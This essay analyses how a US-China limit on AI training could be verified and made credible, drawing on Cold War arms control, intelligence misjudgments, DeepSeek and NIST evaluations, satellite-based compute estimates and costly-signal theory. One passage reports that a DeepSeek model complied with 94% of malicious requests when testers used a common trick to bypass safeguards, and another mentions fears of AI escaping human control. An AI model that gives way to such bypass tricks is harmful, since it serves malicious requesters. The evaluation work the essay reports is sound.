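Agreements with strong inspections have become rare again. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, Uppsala University, September 2026) analyzes 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight, not even self-reporting or a procedure for raising concerns. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

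The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and some of its classifications are doubtful. For example, it places the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s in the era of independent inspection, although the resulting agreements relied on satellites. Tefera and colleagues call the lack of oversight a fragile political choice. But some agreements, such as the battleship treaties, needed no inspectors, so the 40% does not measure how many agreements were unverifiable.

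*Trust but Quantify*, a companion piece by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as how intrusive inspections could be and whether a state could refuse them. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. The four highest scores, between 49 and 59, went to the START I and New START treaties on nuclear weapons, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

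The United States negotiated all four agreements with a less open government, so a democracy and an autocracy can agree to intrusive inspections. Such pairings may even make these inspections more common among existing agreements, because friendly democracies have less reason to inspect one another. The scores don't cover the many negotiations between rivals that failed.

### Telling a weapon from a product

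The technology itself also affects how much inspectors need to see. In 2023 Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe rated 24 military technologies, each with civilian counterparts, on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Giving inspectors access to a highly integrated technology exposes more unrelated secrets.

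| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle. American officials regarded the shuttle as civilian but found no way to prove it.

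Limits on a technology can become easier to verify over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers, but in 1972 they signed the first SALT agreements, which did not require inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe stress changes in the missiles. Early missiles used the same boosters and launch sites as space rockets, but by the 1970s they were in underground silos and easy to recognise. If both explanations are right, negotiators can make an AI limit easier to verify by improving the sensors or by limiting something easier to recognise.

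Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and for finished models they are probably right. A company and a military hacking unit can use the same model to find software flaws, and its weights don't show which purpose it serves. A user can switch between the two in minutes. AI is also spreading into so many military and commercial systems that inspecting it could reveal something about almost all of them.

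The largest training runs belong elsewhere in the table. Their need for chips and power makes them harder to hide. More importantly, if an agreement caps the size of all runs, inspectors only have to measure a run, not decide whether it is military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, to make mechanised armies easier to limit. Nobody would have given up cars for this, and a cap on AI training would also mean giving up commercial products.

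Such a cap would make AI more like warships and aircraft, for which governments have made do with restricted inspections. It would not reduce integration, because the same data centre may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley similarly places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology. He warns that this position may not last, since developers are learning to get more from each chip and to improve models after training.

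Vaynman and Volpe propose a different remedy in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Leading states and companies would form a cartel that required military AI to be recognisable, for instance by running on separate hardware or carrying a watermark that others could check. Companies might join to win government contracts. The plan would help with an agreement on weapons, but not with one to prevent the development of dangerous civilian models.

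### Who would lose more from an AI inspection?

Inspectors in a Chinese data centre might learn how many foreign chips it had obtained despite American export controls, or come across systems for monitoring citizens. Chinese leaders would have military, economic and domestic reasons to object, much as Soviet leaders did.

American objections would come largely from companies. Inspecting a model carries a risk that inspecting a missile does not, because anyone who copies the model's weights has the model. Even a description of how a laboratory trains its models could save a competitor months of work. American developers are ahead and have more of these secrets to lose, so inspections could worry the United States more than they did in the Cold War. Industry has influenced earlier negotiations too. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to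 protect their trade secrets, and disputes over commercial confidentiality contributed to the failure of an inspection system for biological weapons.

The open state's advantage in the model therefore looks weaker for AI. American newspapers and company filings reveal where data centres are and roughly what they cost, but not how the companies train their best AI models.

### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

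Daley argues in the defence publication War on the Rocks that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, monitors might want chip counts, network traffic and details of the work. A rival could use this information to learn how quickly the other country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were. AI makes this worse, because the systems available in five years may extract much more from records that seem harmless today.

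If a government fears that inspections will expose its secrets, it will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and renews the fear of exposure. Better monitoring technology can make this problem worse, because a tool that detects more violations may also reveal more secrets.

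Daley's argument is plausible, but there is no AI agreement to test it on. The missile scanner is a counterexample because it reduced both doubt about compliance and the inspected side's exposure. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability. With it, the inspected side could confirm that monitors had received only the answer to an agreed question.

Some researchers think it is already possible to check compliance without exposing secrets. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which all the parties could examine a program before it ran on private data from several of them, and none had to show its data to the others. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a private checking system that rival states could add to existing data centres.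 The paper is a draft, and Cankaya asks experts to find its mistakes.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, can confirm which model produced an answer, but they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Secure areas built into chips are much faster, but each side has to trust the chip. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with the American scanner. Even after the treaty took effect, it complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. China would have reason to worry about checks run on American-designed chips, and cooperation between partners such as Anthropic and a British agency does not show that rivals would trust the same equipment.

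If governments came to trust private checks, a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating. An essay on the forum LessWrong puts this bluntly in its title, *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*. Suppose a rival thinks a government is equally likely to be honest or cheating. If 95% of cheating governments refuse inspections, and 70% of honest ones also refuse because they fear spies, a refusal raises the chance of cheating only from 50% to 58%. If private checks cut the refusal rate among honest governments to 10%, a refusal would raise that chance to 90%. But if half of honest governments still refused because they distrusted the equipment, the chance would be 66%, and a rival that treated refusal as proof would be wrong about a third of the time.

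## How accurately do rivals judge each other's technological progress?

When a government keeps inspectors out, its rival has to guess what it has built. Early in the Cold War, American analysts both underestimated and overestimated Soviet progress. The first Soviet atomic bomb came about four years before they expected it, and a decade later they thought the Soviet Union had many times more long-range missiles than it did. Such errors matter for AI because a government considering a limit will ask who would be ahead when the limit took effect.

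### Two Soviet surprises

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its view that the most probable date was mid-1953, as Steury recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Its forecasts had become less accurate as analysts studied the question further. In 1946 they had suggested a date between 1950 and 1953, and over the next two years they moved towards the later date.

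American analysts had little data on the Soviet atomic bomb program, because the secret police ran the weapons sites and Soviet physicists no longer discussed atomic energy openly. So the analysts relied on how long each stage had taken in the United States. This is known as mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will behave or develop as one's own country did. It misled them because Soviet scientists had help that the Americans had lacked, including spies, a published American report on the wartime project, and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

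The analysts also discounted good evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work in such quantities, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. But prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore for a project of that size, and the analysts trusted the surveys. Steury also notes that the CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

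Soviet leaders did not announce their first nuclear test. According to *JOE-1* (2009), a National Security Archive account, they did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, and they did not know that it could detect a nuclear explosion from a distance. An American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test within days.

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, the shock was mostly among the American public, who had paid little attention and assumed their own country would be first. Soviet officials had announced their plans for a satellite in 1955, and a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs had published the frequencies it would use. American intelligence agencies had warned that a launch was possible in 1957.

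### The missiles that weren't there

After Sputnik, Americans began to overestimate the Soviet Union. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, and in August 1957 the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that favoured Moscow. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, give the estimates of Soviet strength for about mid-1961:

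| Estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| Air Force view, 1960 | About 200 missiles |
| Army and Navy view, 1960 | About 50 missiles |
| September 1961, after satellite photography | 10–25 launchers |

Even the last figure was somewhat too high. By then the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union, and it may have had more since 1959.

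Missing data caused much of the error. American spy planes had photographed the Soviet test sites but only a small part of the area where missiles might be deployed. Analysts reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show that there was none. This was sound, but it meant that an unsuccessful search did little to lower the estimate. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography than all 24 earlier spy plane flights together, and by the next summer analysts could rule out many suspected sites, though they were still uncertain. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the September estimate that the State Department later published, reported good coverage of just over half of the areas most likely to have missiles. The Air Force disagreed with its count of launchers and thought there were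 about 50.

Soviet leaders also bluffed. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and a CIA paper stated this as fact a few months later. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. American analysts had assumed that a country able to build such a valuable weapon would build it quickly. British analysts had much the same evidence but made more accurate estimates, so the American error probably came from faulty assumptions as well as a lack of data.

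Of the US armed services, the Air Force stood to gain the most from forecasts of a large Soviet missile force, because it would receive much of the money to match it. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) reports that in May 1961 the existing forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from the Army and Navy's 200 missiles to the Air Force's 700. Opposition politicians used leaked estimates against President Eisenhower. But the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, also overestimated the Soviet force by at least a factor of two. Self-interest therefore explains the differences between the services better than it explains why all their forecasts were too high.

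Planning for the worst case can also exaggerate a threat. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has a large hidden force. Preparing would mean a loss of 5, and facing the force unprepared would mean a loss of 100. The average loss from not preparing is 10, twice the loss from preparing, so a careful government prepares even though the force probably does not exist. This is sensible until politicians mistake the plan for a forecast, or the rival sees the preparations and begins its own. Bird and Bird write that the alarm of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

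Soviet secrecy hid how close the country was to an atomic bomb in 1949 and how few long-range missiles it had in 1959. A rival that knows only that a government is hiding something cannot tell whether its estimate of that government's progress is too high or too low.

### DeepSeek: hidden or overlooked?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released R1, an AI model that worked through problems step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well on several tests as OpenAI's o1, the full version of which had come out only the previous month. Later in January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by 17%, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could build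 such a model cheaply, demand for chips would fall.

The comparison with Sputnik was more apt than it sounded, because DeepSeek, like the Soviet Union, had given plenty of notice. In May 2024 it published a paper on its V2 model that described ways to cut the cost of running large models, and its low prices started a price war in China. In August it described a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips that its parent fund had built, and in November it previewed its reasoning model. On 26 December it released V3, the base model for R1, with a long technical report containing the cost figure that later alarmed investors.

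DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Many commentators nevertheless compared this figure with the total budgets of American AI companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

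Most of the surprise therefore came from inattention. The cost figure had been public for a month before the market fell, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued at the time that V3 should have attracted attention when it was released. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and favours restrictions on chip exports to China, but the dates support his argument. Opacity played a larger part in the later dispute over how many chips DeepSeek had and how it had obtained them, which the company's published papers could not settle. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines details of DeepSeek's computing resources that emerged only in 2026, in a leaked transcript of remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

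Later in 2025, NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

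These results corrected the idea that DeepSeek had caught up cheaply, but the agency was not a neutral judge. Its announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". A government that wants to promote its own industry has reason to understate a rival's progress, just as the Air Force had reason to exaggerate it. In this case outsiders could check the results, because DeepSeek had released the models' weights.

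### How large is the gap now?

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) put the model about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. The agency attributed the difference to the choice of tests. The model did well on the public tests DeepSeek had selected, but worse on others, including some the company could not have seen in advance. This time the agency found the model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

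The agency combined the results with a statistical method used in school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The eight-month figure is an average across five subjects, and the gap was much smaller in mathematics than in hacking.

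The gap in chips is larger. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) puts the site at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

They began with satellite photographs of the cooling equipment on the roofs. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power a building can use. They then looked for signs that each building was running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or blurred colours where a fan was turning. Three of the four suitable buildings seemed to be in use. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips Huawei had probably installed,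 assuming four months between sale and use. They converted the total into the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing computing power, and got 81,000.

Each step adds uncertainty. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between about 3% and 12% of its capacity. The estimate is too rough to check compliance with a precise limit on chips, but it is good enough to show which site has more capacity. It will also soon be out of date, because Epoch AI expects the fourth building to raise the total to about 104,000 by late December (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

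One site cannot represent a whole country, but estimates of chip production support the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, mainly because of a shortage of advanced memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Even a very large error in estimating smuggling would therefore not change the conclusion that the United States leads in chip production.

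A count of sites inside China misses the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's capacity. Because the machines are outside China, other governments could in principle learn who uses them, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless it makes providers identify their customers.

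Companies in open societies bluff too. In January 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware) reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at the site, about a third of the capacity the company had claimed. Khrushchev's boast lasted more than two years, partly because nobody outside the Soviet Union could check it that way.

### What Chinese officials cannot see

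The eight-month gap is between released models only. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than eight months.

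Chinese officials can read the proof but cannot test the model that helped produce it. They will soon have even less evidence to judge by if American companies decide to keep their best models for internal use, which Mills says staff are debating for safety reasons. During the Cold War, the closed state was much harder to assess than the open one, but the open state's companies now hold some of the most important secrets in AI.

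Chinese officials may also assume that an American company's secrets belong to the US government. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, came from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent. Yet Chinese military researchers saw it as a sign of American state power, according to a 2025 study by Xiao quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes a writer from a state-owned electronics company who thought Washington had published its military AI plans "in order to widen the gap with potential opponents". The writer concluded that China urgently needed to catch up, so American openness about those plans seems to have increased the pressure to compete.

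A government that fears its rival has a hidden lead is less likely to accept a limit on AI training, because the limit might make that lead permanent. Suppose Chinese leaders would accept a cap that left them no more than 12 months behind the United States. They can see that American models are 8 months ahead, and they think unreleased models are equally likely to add 2 months or 12 to that lead. The average total is 15 months, so they refuse. If the hidden lead is actually 2 months, both governments have lost an agreement that China would have accepted had it known the true gap. American officials could say that the hidden lead was small, but they would say so even if it were large.

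Patell and Guest warn that a government might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. But they also point out that a government that doubts whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States would use it to threaten other countries, needs less reassurance than one that is sure of both.

### When overestimating a rival helps

A government that expects to lose a race has more reason to stop it. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to each government, losing is worth nothing, and a freeze that both sides keep is worth 50. If each government thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, both prefer to race. If each overestimates the other and puts its own chance at 40%, both prefer the freeze. In both cases at least one government is wrong, since their chances of winning must add up to 100%. Accurate information would not necessarily lead to a freeze.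 If both knew that the true chances were 60% and 40%, the leader would refuse the freeze unless it got better terms.

The arms talks of the 1980s offer some support for this argument. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to develop missile defences, including weapons in space. Some historians think that Soviet fear of American technology helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate. But the same fear blocked an agreement at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, because Gorbachev insisted that the Americans confine the research to laboratories and Reagan refused. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, argued that the Soviet Union could defeat such defences. A treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible only when Gorbachev grew less worried and, in February 1987, stopped making limits on the defences a condition for it. The two leaders signed it that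 December.

Inspections may undermine an agreement that one side accepted because it overestimated the other. If American leaders accepted an AI limit because they feared a secret Chinese project, and monitors then found that China had few chips and no such project, the leaders' domestic opponents would ask why the United States had slowed down. China would therefore have a reason to keep its true position vague, as Khrushchev did, even if it intended to comply.

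## How can rivals with different political systems show that they mean restraint?

A government that hides how strong it is may still want its rival to believe that it will keep an agreement. Promising to do so achieves little, because a government that plans to cheat also gains from being trusted and will make the same promise. Reassurance, which means persuading a rival that one does not intend to exploit its restraint, therefore requires a costly signal, which a hostile government would be unwilling to send.

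In Andrew Kydd's formal model of reassurance, published in 2000, a trustworthy government prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit. Reassurance works if trustworthy governments will take bigger risks than untrustworthy ones to reach mutual cooperation. Suppose a government offers to scrap weapons suited to a surprise attack. Scrapping them means a loss of 10 for a government that only wants to defend itself and 40 for one that plans to attack. Winning the rival's trust is worth 20 to the defensive government and 30 to the aggressive one. The defensive government would gain 10 overall and the aggressive one would lose 10, so only the defensive one will scrap the weapons.

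The concession has to be the right size. An aggressive government will copy one that is too small, and a sincere government won't make one so large that a hostile rival could exploit it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it. Their result counts against the view that states must always assume the worst about each other, although a person who misjudges a partner in a laboratory risks far less than a government does.

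### Four ways to pay for a promise

In 2021 Kai Quek distinguished four kinds of costly signal by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later actions. Patell and Guest apply these categories to AI and suggest holding chips abroad, the plan in the last row of this table.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A president publicly promises voters and other governments to keep training runs below a cap |
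| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A government buys expensive monitoring equipment for its data centres |
| Instalment cost | In the future, whatever it does | A government signs a binding ten-year contract to pay for inspectors |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the value if it keeps the promise | A government keeps chips in a neutral country, uses them remotely, and forfeits them if it cheats |

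Spending money is a poor way to show restraint. Suppose a rival's trust is again worth 20 to a defensive government and 30 to an aggressive one. Both will buy monitoring equipment that costs 15, but only the aggressive government will buy it at 25. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion in a formal model of a country about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. An aggressive government has more to gain from keeping its rival calm, so it will pay any price that a peaceful one would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they make it less attractive to cheat later.

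### Could a signal survive a leap in AI?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. This promise is about how a country uses AI rather than how far it develops it, but the two main difficulties they see would also affect a cap on training runs.

One obstacle Patell and Guest identify is the power shift problem. AI could make the gain from breaking a promise of restraint so large that a penalty which deters a government today would be trivial after a breakthrough. The penalty might also shrink, because other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States, and American voters might not want to punish a president who had gained from breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei as evidence that audience costs can make assurances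 credible, but they doubt that ordinary audience costs would be large enough here.

The type shift problem is that a country's leaders may change, or the same leaders may want more once they have more power. In the model, a rival loses 10 if it attacks now and 100 if the other country later dominates it, so it will wait only if it puts the chance of domination at 10% or less. If a restrained government has a 4% chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk passes 10% within three years. A signal that was honest when the government sent it would not prevent this.

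The rival is easier to reassure when it is unsure whether AI could give anyone such power. If it sees only a 30% chance of this, it will wait unless it thinks the other country is more than 33% likely to use that power aggressively. If it also expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then. Patell and Guest consider this uncertainty more realistic than assuming that an American takeover is certain unless someone prevents it. If they are right, governments should find reassurance easier now than after a breakthrough that removes the doubt.

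Patell and Guest propose combining several measures, because no single one would be enough. Regular diplomacy would let officials check whether the other side's aims were changing. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The US president could appoint people with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could tell more than a handful of people in Congress about its most secret AI weapons programmes.

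Congress could also require presidents to consult it before a first strike, but the requirement would need to be worded to cover attacks using AI. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved "members of the armed forces" and lasted more than a week, so it might have missed an AI attack, which could involve no soldiers and take hours. Some of these steps could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were nearly ready.

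Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative options, such as weapons that physically cannot strike first, and systems that would automatically shut down important American assets after a first strike. They admit the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today. Even the plan to keep chips abroad has a weakness, because a country powerful enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to seize the chips back.

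Several of the more practical measures would work only in a country whose legislature can refuse its leader. China's legislature cannot, so China would have fewer ways to constrain its leader. But the American advantage depends on Congress using its powers, and the Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Keeping chips in a neutral country would rely less on either government's institutions, so it may work better between a democracy and an autocracy than the measures that are easier to adopt.

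### How Gorbachev reassured the Americans

Mikhail Gorbachev's success in reassuring the United States is the best evidence that an autocracy can convince a rival of its restraint. The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when he began trying in 1985. He proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, allowed the dissident Natan Sharansky to emigrate and began withdrawing from Afghanistan. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. By then, Ronald Reagan had met Gorbachev several times and had become much warmer towards him. In 1988 Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

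Critics of the treaty replied that it removed missiles that helped deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, while leaving the much larger Soviet army in place. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops without requiring anything in return. He also renounced the use of force to control Eastern Europe. Doug MacEachin of the CIA told senators that if his office had predicted the announcement a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy".

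*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses archival evidence on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance to examine why American officials believed some and not others. Bowen argues that they looked for signs that the Soviet leader was risking his own position by defying powerful groups at home. Gorbachev was doing so in 1988, when senior officers opposed unilateral cuts and he won the leadership's approval for the general plan without giving specific numbers. But American officials dismissed a Soviet troop cut in 1956 because they thought economic trouble had forced it. Officials today might similarly dismiss a Chinese pause in large training runs by attributing it to China's chip shortage.

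American officials sometimes believed that a Soviet signal was genuine without believing that Soviet aims had changed. In 1960 they accepted that Nikita Khrushchev meant to cut 1.2 million troops, but they still distrusted him. In 1989 the new president, George H. W. Bush, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, were similarly cautious. Scowcroft suspected Gorbachev of using a "peace offensive" to divide the Western alliance. That September a presidential directive called for changes to the Soviet armed forces that would be very hard to reverse. By October American intelligence had confirmed that Gorbachev's promised cuts were under way and would seriously weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe.

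Bowen finds that Bush began to change his mind only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a year after the troop announcement. The meeting probably helped, but the Berlin Wall had opened a few weeks earlier, and Gorbachev had let communist governments across Eastern Europe fall without sending troops. Their collapse was much harder to reverse than a troop cut. Kydd also gives much of the credit to costly acts, including the withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe.

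The political risk Gorbachev took at home made him seem more sincere, but it also made him more likely to lose power. Suppose it raised the American estimate of the chance that he was sincere from 40% to 80%, but lowered the chance that he would still be in power two years later from 90% to 60%. The chance that he would be both sincere and still in power would rise only from 36% to 48%. Scowcroft feared that hardliners would overthrow Gorbachev and reverse his policies, and in August 1991 a group of them tried. If Xi Jinping is as firmly in control as he seems, announcing an AI limit would carry little political risk for him. The announcement would therefore be weaker evidence of his sincerity, but he would be more likely to remain in office to keep the limit.

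Gorbachev's political reforms, such as relaxing censorship, also helped, and Reagan gave him credit for them at the 1988 Moscow summit. They were useful evidence about his aims because a leader who only wanted to deceive Washington would have had little reason to let his own citizens criticise the government. But Bush and Scowcroft watched the same reforms and remained doubtful.

Bowen quotes the political scientist William Wohlforth as saying that Gorbachev had to send many signals, while the Americans needed to send him few. This may support Kydd's view that democracies are easier to trust because they make policy in public. However, the Soviet economy was failing, and Gorbachev needed better relations more than Reagan did. Neither the United States nor China needs an AI agreement that badly.

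Gorbachev's success also shows how limited reassurance can be. While he was winning American trust, his government was still running its secret germ weapons programme. The Americans were broadly right that he wanted to end the Cold War, but this did not mean he was keeping every agreement. A Chinese or American leader could likewise sincerely want better relations and still permit a secret AI project.

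### Should a hawk or a dove make the offer?

Reagan was an unlikely peacemaker, having first become a national figure partly by attacking his own party's policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Hawks like him can win Senate approval for treaties more easily than doves, and they may also have an electoral reason to negotiate. In a 2005 article on whether hawks or doves deliver peace, Kenneth Schultz pointed out that a hawkish party moves towards the political centre when it offers to cooperate with a rival, which may win it votes. A dovish leader who makes the same offer may look weak.

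Schultz's explanation relies on elections, but most international rivalries include at least one leader who doesn't face them. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) extends the argument to autocracies. To make peace with a rival, a leader must be willing to negotiate and able to win support at home. Doves are more willing to negotiate, but hawks find it easier to persuade the public, because voters assume that a hawk would not compromise without good reason. An autocrat has less need to persuade the public, so willingness matters more. The most promising pair is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove.

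Powerful party officials can remove some autocrats, but Goldfien argues that this doesn't give autocratic hawks the advantage that democratic hawks get from voters. Voters trust a hawk's judgment partly because they know less than the leader about the rival. Senior party officials usually have good information and can decide for themselves whether a deal is wise.

The article compares Reagan and Gorbachev with Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who made peace in the late 1970s. Begin's reputation as a hardliner helped him persuade Israelis to give up the Sinai Peninsula, and about three quarters of them supported the deal just before parliament voted on it. Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977. His police broke up student protests against the trip, and he kept negotiating even after several ministers and aides resigned. Sadat thought a strong Israeli leader was more likely to deliver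 peace than a friendly one. Gorbachev later said something similar about Reagan, that his most important quality was that Americans trusted him.

Both cases fit the argument, but in both the pairing that Goldfien expected to work did work, so they can't show how often the same pairing fails or other pairings succeed. Mao Zedong told Richard Nixon that he preferred dealing with "rightists", but Mao is hard to describe as a dove. A shared fear of the Soviet Union probably explains the opening between China and the United States better than Mao's temperament does.

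An autocratic dove may also be less secure than the argument suggests, because a leader who doesn't have to fear voters may still have to fear the military. Goldfien found no evidence that Reagan worried about Soviet public opinion stopping Gorbachev, but Bush and Scowcroft worried about the army and party hardliners. In Egypt, Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, though the peace treaty survived him.

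For an AI agreement, this research is more encouraging about Trump, a sceptic of AI regulation, than about Xi. Xi is hard to see as a dove after more than a decade of military expansion and pressure on China's neighbours. But a leader can be hawkish towards another country without being hawkish about AI. He might distrust Washington and still want limits on AI because he fears losing control of it.

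### What did the signals of 2026 cost?

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, ran an essay warning that AI might escape human control and endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, considered it the strongest such language to appear in a party outlet of that authority, according to a LessWrong post that month. Officials read the journal to learn the party's thinking, so the essay may make it slightly awkward for the leadership to dismiss these dangers later. Otherwise the party sacrificed almost nothing, since it gave up no chips or models and could easily publish a different view.

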